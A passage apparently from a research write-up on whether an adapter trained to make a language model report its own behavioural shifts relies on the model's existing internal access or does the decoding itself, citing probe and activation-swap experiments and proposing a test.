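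The probe in the August experiment, however, was deliberately built as a new decoder, and it matched or beat the ordinary adapter's average score in two of the three tests, so success at choosing the right label is not evidence of prior access. Yoshida and colleagues also swapped activations between models that had become safer and models that had become riskier. The base model's late layers influenced the reported direction more than the adapter's direct output did. This suggests that the adapter relies on mechanisms already in the model, although those layers were also processing whatever the adapter had changed earlier.

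Researchers could test this more directly by measuring the overlap between decisions and reports, as Atkinson and colleagues did, before training an adapter to produce reports. If the adapter later works only on models that already showed this overlap, it is probably using access those models already had. If it works equally well on the others, it is probably doing the decoding itself.
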